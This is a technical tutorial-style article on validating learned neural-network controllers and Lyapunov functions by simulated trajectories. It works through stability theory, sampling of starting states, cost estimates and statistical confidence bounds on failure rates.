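# Checking learned controllers and Lyapunov functions with simulated trajectories instead of formal proof

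## Stability, Lyapunov functions and three ways of checking them

A feedback controller is a rule that reads the state of a physical system and sets its inputs, such as the torque on a joint or the thrust of a drone's propellers. Engineers increasingly use neural networks as controllers because a network can represent behaviour too complex to write down by hand. But a network comes with no guarantee, so a drone that has righted itself in every test may still fall from a tilt that nobody tried.

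Control theory usually guarantees that a system will reach its target by using a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state, like height in a bowl. The number falls as the system moves and is lowest only at the target. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the method in 1892. Researchers now train one neural network as the controller and a second as its Lyapunov function. They then have two claims to check, that the controller steers the system to its target and that the second network is a Lyapunov function. If the second claim holds over a suitable region, the first follows there. But a controller can reach the target even when the second network is not a Lyapunov function, so evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, though readers can easily confuse the two.

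### The closed loop and its region of attraction

The state of a pendulum is two numbers, its angle and its angular velocity. A drone with four rotors needs twelve, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change. We write x for the state and u for the controller's output. The physics gives the state's rate of change as dx/dt = g(x, u). With a controller u(x), this rate depends only on the state, which gives the closed-loop system dx/dt = f(x), where f(x) = g(x, u(x)).

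An equilibrium is a state x* with f(x*) = 0, so a system that starts there stays there. For a drone, the target equilibrium might be level hovering at a chosen point. A learned controller does not automatically make the target an equilibrium, because its output there must exactly balance gravity. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, therefore build the correct output at the target into the controller's formula. They report that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems, by Chang and colleagues (2019) and by Wang and Fazlyab (2024), mishandled this condition, so the target was not an equilibrium and the claimed convergence guarantee was unsound.

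The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to x* as time goes to infinity. It is usually smaller than the whole space, as in the one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³ from Tedrake's course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024). The state converges to zero if it starts at 0.9, stays at 1 if it starts there, and grows without bound if it starts at 1.1. The region of attraction of x* = 0 is the open interval from −1 to 1. For a drone with limited thrust, the boundary generally has no formula, so researchers have to estimate it.

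That estimate relies on forward invariance and sublevel sets. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts inside it leaves. A sublevel set of a function V contains all states at which V is at most some value c, like the part of the bowl below a waterline. If V decreases along trajectories at every point on the waterline, no trajectory can cross it outwards, so a bounded sublevel set is forward invariant.

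### Lyapunov's theorem

Let S be a closed, bounded and forward invariant set that contains the equilibrium x*, and let V be a continuously differentiable function on S. Suppose that

1. V(x*) = 0;
2. V(x) > 0 at every other state of S;
3. ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state of S.

Then every trajectory that starts in S converges to x*, so S lies inside the region of attraction. The third line is the decrease condition. Its expression is the gradient of V multiplied by the direction of motion, which by the chain rule equals the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x. The condition must exclude x* because nothing moves there, so the rate is zero.

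*Nonlinear Systems and Control* (Schuster, 2024) gives the full proof, which is short. Along any trajectory, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. Suppose that limit were positive. The trajectory would then stay outside some small ball around x*. On the part of S outside that ball, the rate of change of V has a negative maximum, −γ. V would therefore drop by at least γt after time t and eventually become negative, which the first two conditions forbid. So the limit is zero, and the trajectory converges to the target, the only state where V = 0.

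In practice S is nearly always a sublevel set of V. Tedrake notes that a bounded sublevel set on which V falls is automatically forward invariant. In his one-dimensional example, V = ½x² has the time derivative −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every nonzero x strictly between −1 and 1, and the sublevel sets of V fill the entire region of attraction. If researchers check V only inside a box and the sublevel set reaches the wall of the box, a trajectory might leave through the wall while V is still falling. Li and colleagues therefore also require the motion to point inwards there.

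A simulation follows one starting state for a limited period, while convergence is a statement about all starting states and unlimited time. The theorem removes time from the problem because its decrease condition concerns a single instant. Anyone who knows V and f can evaluate that condition at a given state by multiplication. LAAS's lecture slides, *Stability Analysis*, list the advantage as "no need to solve any differential equation". *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) similarly notes that, for systems that move in discrete steps, it is enough for V to fall over one step from every state of a sublevel set, with no need to follow whole trajectories. The condition must still hold at infinitely many states, and establishing this is the hard part for a neural network.

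The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a system may be stable even when a particular V fails them. For example, a hanging pendulum with friction comes to rest, but its mechanical energy, a natural choice for V, does not satisfy the strict decrease condition. Friction reduces the energy at a rate proportional to the square of the angular velocity, which is momentarily zero at the end of each swing. The energy therefore stops falling at a state that is not an equilibrium. LaSalle's theorem, an extension of Lyapunov's, can still use this V to prove that the pendulum comes to rest, because it allows V to stop decreasing at some states as long as the system cannot remain at any of them except the target. Schuster also gives a second function for the same pendulum, which includes a quadratic term mixing angle and velocity and satisfies the strict condition near the resting position.

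### Training a controller and a candidate together

A learned V is only a Lyapunov candidate until someone has shown that it meets the Lyapunov conditions. Richards and colleagues trained a candidate for a given controller. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) trained a neural controller and a neural candidate together, and to their knowledge were the first to do so.

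In outline the procedure is as follows. The program draws a batch of states from a region around the target. At each state it computes the controller's output, the resulting motion and the rate of change of V. A state where V falls contributes nothing to the training loss, and a state where V rises contributes the amount of the rise:

loss = sum over sampled states xᵢ of max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ)).

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the loss. Because f includes the controller, gradient descent can remove a violation by changing either V or the controller. Dai and colleagues use the discrete-time version, in which V must shrink by a fixed fraction at each step, and add a similar penalty wherever V is not sufficiently positive.

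If nothing requires V to be positive, a V that equals zero everywhere minimizes the loss, since it never rises. Researchers therefore build some of the theorem's conditions into the structure of the network. Richards and colleagues take the squared length of a network's output vector and restrict the layers so that only the target maps to zero, which makes the first two conditions true for any weights. Dai and colleagues subtract the network's value at the target and add a term that grows with distance from it. Training still has to make V decrease along the motion, because that condition depends on the physics as well as on the networks.

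The choice of sampled states matters a good deal. For a cart balancing a pole, Li and colleagues found that the final estimate of the region of attraction filled less than 1% of the training box, so almost all uniform random draws would have fallen outside it. Using only points outside the estimate tends to shrink the sublevel set towards the target, but using only points inside gives no signal to enlarge it. Their method uses gradient steps to move one batch of sampled points into the current estimate and another towards its outside. A second training stage then searches for states that violate the decrease condition and trains on them.

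A low loss describes only the states the program sampled, however it picked them. Dai and colleagues call success on sampled states necessary for the condition to hold at every state, but it is not sufficient. Ten values per coordinate give 100 grid points for a pendulum and a trillion for a twelve-dimensional drone, and even the trillion leave gaps. The average loss can also be small while a few states still violate the condition slightly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on proving properties of learned controllers, contrasts such proofs with ordinary machine learning tasks, where a model may make some errors on its test set. For the proof, a single violating state is enough to make the theorem's third condition false.

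### A working controller with a false certificate

A system with two state variables is enough to separate the two claims. Let

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂,

where the prime means rate of change. This is a weight on a spring with friction: x₁ is its displacement and x₂ its velocity. It can stand for any closed loop whose controller does its job. The matrix of the system has eigenvalues −½ ± 0.87i, and since their real parts are negative, every trajectory converges to the origin. The region of attraction is the whole plane.

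Now suppose that training had produced the candidate V = x₁² + 4x₂². It is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

2x₁x₂ + 8x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −6x₁x₂ − 8x₂².

At (1, −0.5) this comes to 3 − 2 = +1, so V is rising there. The weight is moving inwards and speeding up, and V counts speed so heavily that the increase from speed exceeds the decrease from displacement. From there, V climbs from 2 to about 2.17 before it begins to fall, and it rises again briefly after each turning point of the swing. The set where V is at most 2 is therefore not forward invariant. Yet every simulation started in that set would converge, so a trajectory check would return a perfect score.

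The same system does have a valid certificate. The standard way to find one for a stable linear system is to solve the Lyapunov equation, which gives a quadratic V with a prescribed rate of decrease. Here it gives V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². This equals (x₂ + ½x₁)² + 1.25x₁², so it is positive away from the origin, and its rate of change is exactly −(x₁² + x₂²). The table compares both functions with the mechanical energy, which behaves as it does for the pendulum.

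| Candidate V | Rate of change along the motion | Decrease condition |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 4x₂² | −6x₁x₂ − 8x₂² | Fails: V rises at (1, −0.5) |
| ½(x₁² + x₂²) | −x₂² | Fails: V stands still wherever x₂ = 0 |
| 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² | −(x₁² + x₂²) | Holds everywhere except the origin, as required |

All three rows describe the same motion. V plays no part in producing the trajectory, so checking whether a simulated state reaches the origin cannot distinguish the rows, however long or accurate the simulation of x₁ and x₂ is.

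The example also shows how a training sample can miss a violation. With the factor 4, V rises in about a fifth of all directions from the origin, and even a small random sample would probably include one. With 1.01 instead, the candidate is still invalid, but V rises in only about 0.3% of directions. A hundred states drawn in random directions would then miss all of those directions nearly three times in four. A sampled state at distance 1 from the origin that did lie in one of them would add at most 0.00005 to the loss.

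Converging trajectories can therefore support a controller without showing that its Lyapunov function is valid. Dai and colleagues cite the well-known converse result that a stable system always has some Lyapunov function, but the trained network need not be one. Li and colleagues' results show this gap in trained networks. When they stopped after the first of their two training stages, on the cart with a pole and on a drone confined to a vertical plane, the networks passed the trajectory check in 100% of runs but failed both checks on the decrease condition in every run. In such cases the simulations are evidence that the controller works, but there is no proof that the sublevel set of V is a region of attraction. This did no harm in the linear example, where every starting state converges. In a system with a bounded region of attraction, a sublevel set of an invalid V might extend outside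 that region.

### The three checks

Li and colleagues use three checks, each stronger and harder to carry out than the last. A trajectory check samples starting states, simulates the closed loop from each and tests whether it converges. This tests the controller directly but V only indirectly. A counterexample search uses gradients, usually through projected gradient descent (PGD), to look for a state that violates the decrease condition. Formal verification, if it succeeds, proves by computation that a stated condition holds for every state in a region.

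## How a trajectory check is carried out

Li and colleagues apply the trajectory check to each trained model before the two stricter checks. To run it, the researcher chooses a sublevel set of V, a method for sampling starting states from it, the simulation settings and a test for convergence, and these choices determine what a perfect score means.

### Choosing the sublevel set

The researcher first chooses the value c that bounds the sublevel set of the Lyapunov function V. A larger set means a stronger claim about the controller, but the set should stay inside the box on which the networks were trained, so the limit for c is the smallest value V takes on the walls of the box. *Approximate Optimal Controller Synthesis for Cart-Poles and Quadrotors via Sums-of-Squares* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule for polynomial functions and proves that the resulting set is forward invariant.

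Li and colleagues' V always lies between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. In their published examples, the threshold c ranges from 0.99 for several systems with two state variables to 0.89 for two systems with six. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) fixes c at 1 and adjusts V during training instead. Its V also depends on an outside quantity that changes over time, such as a force pushing on a drone, so a state belongs to the set only if V is at most 1 for every value of that quantity. For the drone, the paper approximates this condition with a grid of 27 values, so testing one state takes 27 evaluations of V.

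If c is too large, the set extends beyond the region of attraction and some trajectories fail to converge. The researcher can lower c until the failures stop, but should then draw new starting states for the final count, because they used the old ones to choose c.

### Drawing the starting states

The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws states uniformly from the box and keeps those where V is at most c. The kept states are uniformly distributed over the sublevel set, so the fraction of them from which the controller fails estimates the corresponding fraction of the set's volume.

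But the set may fill very little of the box. Dividing the average volumes that Li and colleagues report by the volumes of their example training boxes gives roughly 15% to 29% for systems with two state variables, 0.6% for the cart with a pole (four variables), and 0.2% to 0.4% for systems with six. At 0.6%, the program draws about 160 states for each one it keeps.

That is still practical, because a rejected draw takes one evaluation of V, while a simulation of 10,000 steps takes at least 10,000 evaluations of the controller. It becomes impractical in higher dimensions, where far more draws are rejected. A ball half as wide as the box around it fills about 20% of the box in two dimensions and about 0.13% in six. In twelve dimensions, only one draw in 12.6 million lands in the ball, so drawing the starting states would take far more computation than simulating them.

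Gradient-guided sampling avoids this waste by moving points into the set instead of discarding them. The program draws states from the box and reduces

max(0, V(x) − c)

by gradient descent on x, with the network weights held fixed. After each step it moves any point that has left the box back to the nearest point of the box, which is the "projected" part of projected gradient descent. Li and colleagues use this method to select training states, and also to start the simulations that decide how far to enlarge the training box. They do not state how they drew the starting states for the final check.

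The resulting distribution is not uniform. The expression above is zero everywhere inside the set, so a point stops moving soon after it enters. Points that began inside stay where they were, but for the cart these are fewer than one in a hundred. Nearly all the others end up close to the boundary V = c, and they gather wherever the gradient of V leads them. In high dimension a uniform sample also lies mostly near the boundary (72% of the volume of a twelve-dimensional ball is in the outer tenth of its radius), but it covers all directions in proportion to their volume, which the gradient-guided sample does not.

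The failure rate among gradient-guided states does not estimate the fraction of the set's volume where the controller fails. These states can still help find failures, since the controller is most likely to fail at the edge of the set. A random walk that starts inside the set and discards any step that would leave it can approach a uniform distribution with fewer rejections, but successive states are correlated and the walk may need many steps to cover the set.

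### Simulating and testing for convergence

From each starting state the program computes the motion in small time steps. The simplest integrator, forward Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by the step length h and adds the result to the state:

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h·f(x(t)).

This takes one evaluation of the controller per step. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method takes four, but it is usually much more accurate at the same step length. Simulating a horizon T with step length h takes T/h steps, so 10 seconds at 0.001 seconds per step takes 10,000 steps. Li and colleagues warn that too large a step can make converging trajectories appear not to converge. A later section covers this and other simulation errors.

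A finite simulation cannot reach the limit in the definition of convergence, so the program usually tests whether the final state lies within some tolerance of the target. The horizon must be long enough for converging trajectories to come within that tolerance. In the weight-and-spring example of the previous section, the distance to the target shrinks roughly like e^(−t/2). A trajectory that starts at distance 1 needs about 14 units of time to come within 0.001, and after 10 units it is still about 0.007 away. A horizon of 10 with a tolerance of 0.001 would therefore fail most trajectories, even though the system always converges.

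The tolerance also depends on the units. Li and colleagues' final training box for a drone in a vertical plane spans ±12 in horizontal position but ±88.8 in rotation rate. A single tolerance on the Euclidean distance treats an error of 0.1 in position as equally serious as an error of 0.1 in rotation rate, so setting a tolerance for each coordinate is often better. Requiring the trajectory to stay within the tolerance for the last second or so also helps, because a trajectory can pass close to the target and leave again.

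The program then counts the trajectories that failed, including any that left the range where the model is valid or produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. The next section covers the statistical question of how small a failure rate can be inferred when no trajectory fails.

### Three versions of the check

The least demanding version tests only whether each trajectory converges. If they all do, this supports the claim that the sublevel set lies inside the region of attraction, but not the claim that V is a Lyapunov function, as the spring example showed.

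A second version also requires each trajectory to stay in the sublevel set throughout. The program records the highest value of V along each trajectory and compares it with c. This tests whether the set is forward invariant, which matters if the set is meant to keep a drone away from a wall. A trajectory can still pass if V rises along part of it, as long as the trajectory stays in the set.

The strictest version requires the trajectory to converge and V to fall at every step, so it tests the decrease condition itself at the states the trajectories visit. A trajectory that passes this version also passes the second one, at least at the recorded times, because V stays below c if it falls at every step. Convergence needs its own test because V could keep falling towards a value above zero.

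The table compares the versions of the check on the spring system, using the three candidates from the previous section. Starting states are drawn uniformly from a sublevel set, the simulation is accurate and the horizon is long enough.

| Candidate V | Converges | Converges and stays in the set | Converges and V falls at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 4x₂² (invalid) | All pass | About 13% fail | All fail |
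| ½(x₁² + x₂²) (strict decrease fails) | All pass | All pass | All pass |
| 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² (valid) | All pass | All pass | All pass |

In the first row, every trajectory spirals inwards and, once every half-turn, passes through the directions in which V rises, so all of them fail the strictest version of the check. V rises far enough to cross the waterline only on trajectories that start near it. In the second row, mechanical energy passes even the strictest version although it breaks the decrease condition, because it stops falling only for an instant and is still lower at each step than at the one before.

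Following V along trajectories can also find violations that separate random states miss. With the factor 1.01 instead of 4, a hundred random states would probably miss every direction in which V rises, but a single trajectory crosses these directions every half-turn. Each crossing takes about 0.01 units of time, so a simulation with steps of 0.001 records about ten states during it, while one with steps of 0.1 would usually skip it. Over each of these shorter steps, V rises by only about 5 parts in 100 million, too little to register reliably in the single-precision arithmetic common in neural-network code. Computing ∇V·f at each recorded state is therefore safer than comparing successive values of V.

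This works so well for the spring system because each of its trajectories turns through every direction. In a twelve-dimensional system, trajectories might never pass through a small region of violations. Trajectories also spend much of their time near the target. In the spring example, the distance to the target falls to a tenth of its starting value after about 4.6 units of time, so more than half the states recorded in a run of 10 units lie within that smaller distance. A million trajectories of 10,000 steps test the decrease condition at ten billion states, but these are therefore far less informative than ten billion independent states.

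### What published checks did

Li and colleagues use the version that tests only convergence. For a twelve-dimensional drone, they simulated over a million trajectories from the sublevel set. They cite three earlier works as precedents for this kind of controller validation, but those works did rather different things.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven optimal control of unknown nonlinear dynamical systems using the Koopman operator*, learned a model of each system from data and computed a controller for that model. They then tested the controller on the true equations from 50 random starting states per system, in up to nine dimensions. The states came from a fixed box, not a sublevel set. They added up a running cost, which grows while the state is away from the target or the controller is acting, rather than counting passes. The average cost differed by 0.00001 to 0.001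 from that of a controller computed from the true equations. This is an indirect test of convergence, because a trajectory that settled away from the target would keep adding to the cost.

In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) varied the physical model at random. In their test on a nine-dimensional drone, every run started from the same state and only the drone's mass changed. This test measures how well the controller copes with an uncertain mass, but it shows little about the size of the controller's region of attraction. For another drone flying among obstacles, they counted a run as successful if it came within 0.3 of the goal without a collision, and 83% did. They needed some tolerance because no single control input holds the drone at the target for every possible value of an uncertain parameter, so the drone can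 settle slightly off it. They examined their certificate separately, on grids of states, and wrote that good empirical performance does not replace rigorous verification.

The work of Yang and colleagues is a weaker precedent for checking by simulation. They simulate a drone balancing itself, but they obtain their guaranteed region through sum-of-squares optimization, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They also distinguish the region of attraction from the smaller invariant set in which their guarantees hold. Convergence alone does not show that a trajectory started in that smaller set.

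Niloy and colleagues describe the strictest version of the check, in which the state must converge and V must decrease along the whole trajectory, but their results table gives only the share of trajectories that converged. They drew a second batch of a million starting states from the whole region of interest to test the controller outside the sublevel set.

Their systems also require choosing how the outside quantity changes over time, because the claimed region has to hold for every way it can change. For each system, they simulated every starting state under a single pattern of change, so even with a million starting states, the other patterns went untested. For a pendulum, the quantity is the effectiveness of the motor, which follows 0.6 + 0.4cos(0.25t). Every run starts with the motor at full effectiveness and reaches the lowest value, 0.2, only after about 12.6 seconds, when many trajectories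 may already have settled.

The table sets out the protocols of the three groups that drew starting states from a whole region.

| Work | Starting states | Horizon | Step and integrator | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 50 per system, from a box | 10 s | Not stated | No numerical rule; average cost compared with a reference controller |
| Li and colleagues | Over 10⁶ for the twelve-dimensional drone, from the sublevel set | Not stated | Not stated | Convergence; tolerance not stated |
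| Niloy and colleagues | 10⁶ from the sublevel set and 10⁶ from the region of interest, per system | Not stated | Not stated | Convergence and V falling; tolerance not stated |

Li and colleagues mention Euler steps of 0.001 seconds, but for computing a quantity in the training loss, not for the trajectory check. Those simulations last about 50 steps, or 0.05 seconds, which is much too short to show convergence. Neither their paper nor the one by Niloy and colleagues gives enough detail to repeat its check exactly, or to tell how close to the target a trajectory had to come. Both groups have released code, which may supply some of the missing details.

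### The cost of a million trajectories

The number of controller evaluations is

N × (T/h) × s,

where N is the number of trajectories, T the horizon, h the time step and s the number of evaluations the integrator makes per step. A million trajectories of 10 seconds at 0.001-second steps need 10¹⁰ evaluations with forward Euler and 4 × 10¹⁰ with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. Ten times as many trajectories, a horizon ten times as long or a step ten times as short each multiply the total by ten. Testing V at every step adds another 10¹⁰ evaluations, this time of V.

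The trajectories are independent, so a graphics processor can advance them all at once. The steps within a trajectory must run in order because each starts from the state the previous step produced. A longer horizon therefore lengthens the run even when there are spare processors, but adding trajectories may not. The program needs little memory if it keeps only the current states and the highest V so far. A million twelve-dimensional states take 48 megabytes in single precision, but storing every state over 10,000 steps would take 480 gigabytes.

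Niloy and colleagues' drone controller has about 17,000 weights, so evaluating it once takes roughly 34,000 additions and multiplications. A modern graphics processor could plausibly sustain 10¹³ operations per second, and at that rate 10¹⁰ evaluations would take about 34 seconds. Simulating the physics, transferring data and running any tests on V would take additional time.

Other controllers can be far slower. Dawson and colleagues' controller solves a small optimization problem at every step, which took 9.7 milliseconds on a laptop for the nine-dimensional drone. At that speed, 10¹⁰ evaluations run one after another would take about three years.

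For a fixed number of trajectories, adding dimensions to the system increases the computing time only slightly. Giving Niloy and colleagues' controller six more inputs would increase its number of weights by about 2%. Dimension matters much more if the starting states must cover the set as densely as they would in fewer dimensions. Simulating from the trillion grid points of the previous section, a million times as many starting states as before, would take about thirteen months instead of 34 seconds.

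These times are estimates, because Zeng et al., Li et al. and Niloy et al. do not report how long their simulations took. Li et al. do give times for training and formal verification.

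## What a run of successful trajectories supports

If a million simulated trajectories all converge, the next one may still fail, but failures are probably rare among starting states drawn in the same way. A short calculation shows how rare, without involving the physics, the networks or the number of state variables.

### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn starting state fails the check. It is a fixed number that the researcher does not know. One trajectory passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent trajectories all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. This equals 5% when

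p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If all N trajectories succeed, the researcher can state with 95% confidence that p, the probability that a trajectory fails, is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For any larger p, the probability of N successes would be below 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large N the bound is close to 3/N.

A million successes bound the failure probability at about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a billion needs about 3 billion successes, or 28 hours of computing at the previous section's estimate of 34 seconds per million trajectories. Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional trajectories than shrinking the bound. After N successes, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is about ln(1/δ)/N, so going from 95% to 99.9999999% confidence makes the bound only about seven times larger.

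If some trajectories fail, the researcher can still bound p. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, give the general formula. With r failures, the bound is the value of ε at which a run of N trajectories would have r or fewer failures with probability δ:

sum over k from 0 to r of C(N, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(N−k) = δ.

At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 4.7/N after one failure in N trajectories and 6.3/N after two. One genuine failure in a million trajectories barely changes the bound, but it disproves the claim that the whole sublevel set lies inside the region of attraction.

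The 95% describes the testing procedure, and it no longer holds if the researcher repeats that procedure until a controller passes. Suppose a team trains 20 controllers that each fail from 3 in a million starting states, and tests each on a million trajectories. Each controller has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one shows none is 64%. The team should retest the controller it picks on new starting states, or divide the 5% among the 20 tests.

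A similar error can occur in published guarantees. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, argue that one earlier work used the same confidence level at several stages of inference without dividing it among them. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes guarantees that hold with high confidence but allow a small failure probability.

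### What the probability refers to

The value of p depends on the distribution of the starting states. It is a fraction of the sublevel set's volume only if the researcher draws those states uniformly, and gradient-guided sampling does not draw them that way. Li and colleagues do not say how they drew their starting states, so even if all their drone trajectories converged, readers would not know which distribution the 3 in a million refers to.

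Because p is an average over starting states, it does not describe the worst one. In a deterministic simulation, each state either always passes or always fails. The bound applies to a drone in use only if its starting states follow the same distribution as those in the test.

The meaning of p also depends on what the check counts as a failure. With the invalid V = x₁² + 4x₂² from the spring example, a million trajectories would all pass a test for convergence alone, which bounds p at 3 in a million, but they would all fail if V must also decrease at every step.

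Each trajectory counts as one sample, however many states the program records along it. In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note that guarantees of this kind typically require independent samples, each from its own trajectory. They add that collecting so many trajectories is rarely practical on physical equipment, so these methods mainly suit simulators.

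### A bad region that a million trajectories miss

Suppose that the sublevel set is a ball in twelve dimensions. Somewhere inside it is a smaller ball, with 0.3 times the radius, from which the controller always fails, and it fails from almost nowhere else. Volume grows with the twelfth power of the radius, so the small ball holds 0.3¹² of the volume, or about 5.3 parts in 10 million. A million uniform draws would land in it 0.53 times on average. The probability that they all miss is

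(1 − 0.00000053)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.59.

The check is therefore more likely than not to find no failures in a controller with a bad region 30% as wide as the whole set. This is consistent with the bound of 3 in a million, since the true failure probability is below it. The researcher would need about 5.6 million draws for a 95% chance of landing in the bad region at least once.

In two dimensions, a ball with 0.3 times the radius of the whole set holds 9% of its volume, so 32 draws are enough for a 95% chance of hitting it. The table's last column gives the radius of the smallest ball that a million draws would hit with 95% probability, as a fraction of the whole set's radius.

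| State variables | Share of volume in a ball of 0.3 times the radius | Chance that a million draws miss it | Smallest radius hit with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Practically zero | 0.0017 |
| 6 | 0.073% | Practically zero | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.000053% | 59% | 0.35 |

More simulation helps little in twelve dimensions. A billion draws instead of a million would reduce the 0.35 only to 0.19.

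A bad region can be easier to find in a real system than in this example. Any trajectory that enters the region also fails, so the states that lead into it count as failures too. How much volume they add depends on the system and can't be determined from the bound on p.

### Fitting V to the same trajectories

The calculation above assumes that the researcher fixed the controller, V and the threshold c before drawing the test states. If training instead adjusted V until it decreased along all N trajectories, V would pass the test on those trajectories regardless of how it behaves elsewhere.

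A correction has to allow for every V that training could have chosen. Suppose there were M possible functions. A function that fails with probability above ε passes N trajectories with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, so the chance that any such function passes is at most M(1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to δ gives a bound of about

ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / N.

A network with 17,000 weights, the size of Niloy and colleagues' drone controller, can take at most 2^544,000 forms if each weight takes 32 bits. The natural logarithm of that number is about 377,000, so the bound on the failure rate would be 38% after a million successful training trajectories, compared with 0.0003% after a million successful new ones.

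This count is crude because many settings of the weights give nearly the same function. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, use a finer measure of how flexible the class of functions is. They draw n starting states independently from one distribution, observe the trajectories of an unknown system, and look for a V that satisfies

∇V(x)·f(x) + α(V(x)) ≤ −γ

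at every time along every trajectory. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and γ is a positive safety margin. They then bound the probability that a new trajectory violates the same condition with zero in place of −γ. With confidence 1 − δ, this probability is at most a constant times

k(log n)³/(γ²n) + log(log(B/γ)/δ)/n,

where k is the number of parameters in V and B limits the size of the expression on the left of the condition. The constant depends on the size of the weights and the smoothness of the functions. The theorem assumes that a suitable V exists in the class, that V is smooth, and that all trajectories stay in a bounded set. The margin causes a difficulty for systems that converge. Near the equilibrium both terms on the left of the condition approach zero, so it can hold only along trajectories that stop short of the equilibrium.

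So the error falls roughly as k/n. This explains why more data helps, but it seldom gives a usable number. For 1,000 parameters and a million trajectories, with every other constant set to 1, the first term is about 2.6, which doesn't limit the error because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Boffi and colleagues tested learned Lyapunov functions on trajectories not used for training. They simulated a four-legged robot that received a random push and returned to standing under a hand-tuned controller, and trained the Lyapunov function V on 50,000 such trajectories. Tests on 10,000 new trajectories gave a median upper bound of 1.11%, at 99% confidence, on the share that violate the decrease condition at some step. When they instead set aside a tenth of the 50,000 for testing, the median bound was 1.99%. If none of the 10,000 new trajectories had violated the condition, the bound would have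 been about 0.05%, so the learned functions typically failed on some of them. These were failures of V and do not mean that the robot fell.

Boffi and colleagues also convert the probability into a statement about individual states by assuming incremental stability, which limits how far apart two trajectories can get, depending on how close together they started. A set of violating starting states that fills only a fraction ε of the volume cannot contain a ball above a certain size, so every violating start away from the edge of the region has a non-violating one nearby, and the two trajectories stay close. V therefore satisfies a slightly weaker decrease condition along all trajectories that start away from the edge, except in a ball around the equilibrium.

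The number of trajectories needed again grows exponentially with dimension. In p dimensions, shrinking the exceptional ball to radius ζ takes a number of trajectories proportional to kζ^(−2p). For a radius of 0.1 in twelve dimensions, that is k times 10²⁴, up to a constant. Boffi and colleagues call this growth unavoidable without more structure. The theorem's assumption is also strong. If the distance between trajectories shrinks to zero over time, as it does in one of their examples, every trajectory must converge to the equilibrium. The assumption then already implies that the controller works, although the theorem still adds information about V.

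### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, a method from optimization, avoids the unspecified constants. A condition such as V decreasing at every state is an infinite list of constraints. The researcher draws N of them at random and finds the best solution that satisfies those. If the constraints are convex in d adjustable parameters, and

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

then with confidence 1 − δ the solution violates a newly drawn constraint with probability at most ε. With 100 parameters, a bound of 3 in a million at 95% confidence takes about 69 million samples. Testing a finished V with no failures takes one million.

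The constraints on a neural network are not convex when all its weights can vary. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, therefore train the whole network first and then freeze every layer except the last. Fitting the last layer is then a linear program, which is convex. Their systems include random noise, and their certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal before entering an unsafe region. With a million sampled states and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, they obtained values of ε between 0.000056 and 0.00013 for systems with up to ten state variables. A million tests without a failure would give 0.000021 at the same confidence, so fitting the last layer made ε roughly three to six times larger.

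When Kong and colleagues skipped adjusting the last layer, the pre-trained network violated a condition on at least one sampled state in every case study. Each violation was a counterexample, which was enough to reject the certificate without a statistical bound.

Their samples are states rather than trajectories, so the result is that, with high confidence, the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except on a set of states with probability at most ε. Kong and colleagues note that their bound on reaching the goal follows only if the conditions hold on that set too. Many trajectories can cross the set even if its volume is small. In the twelve-dimensional ball, an inner ball centred on the target with 0.3 times the radius holds 5.3 parts in 10 million of the volume, yet every trajectory that converges to the target from outside must enter it. A million sampled states could easily miss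 a violation there that affects almost every trajectory.

Rickard and colleagues use whole trajectories as samples and train all the weights. During training, their algorithm records a compression set, which is a subset of the trajectories from which it would have produced the same network. If 20 trajectories out of 1,000 are enough to determine the result, the other 980 act somewhat like test data. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that the certificate fails on a new trajectory has an upper bound that depends only on N, δ and the size of the compression set. The trajectories must be independent and come from a distribution in which no single trajectory has positive probability, but the guarantee doesn't require constants describing the system's smoothness.

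One experiment used 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.00001 on a system with two state variables. The bounds were 2.6% for a certificate of reaching a goal, 4.4% for avoiding an unsafe set and 3.5% for both together. Checking the property directly on the same trajectories, without a certificate, gave a bound of 1.1% in seconds, while constructing the certificates took from two to more than four hours on average. For a system with eight state variables, the bounds were 1.9% with a certificate and 1.1% without one. This fits the theory, in which neither bound depends on the number of state variables.

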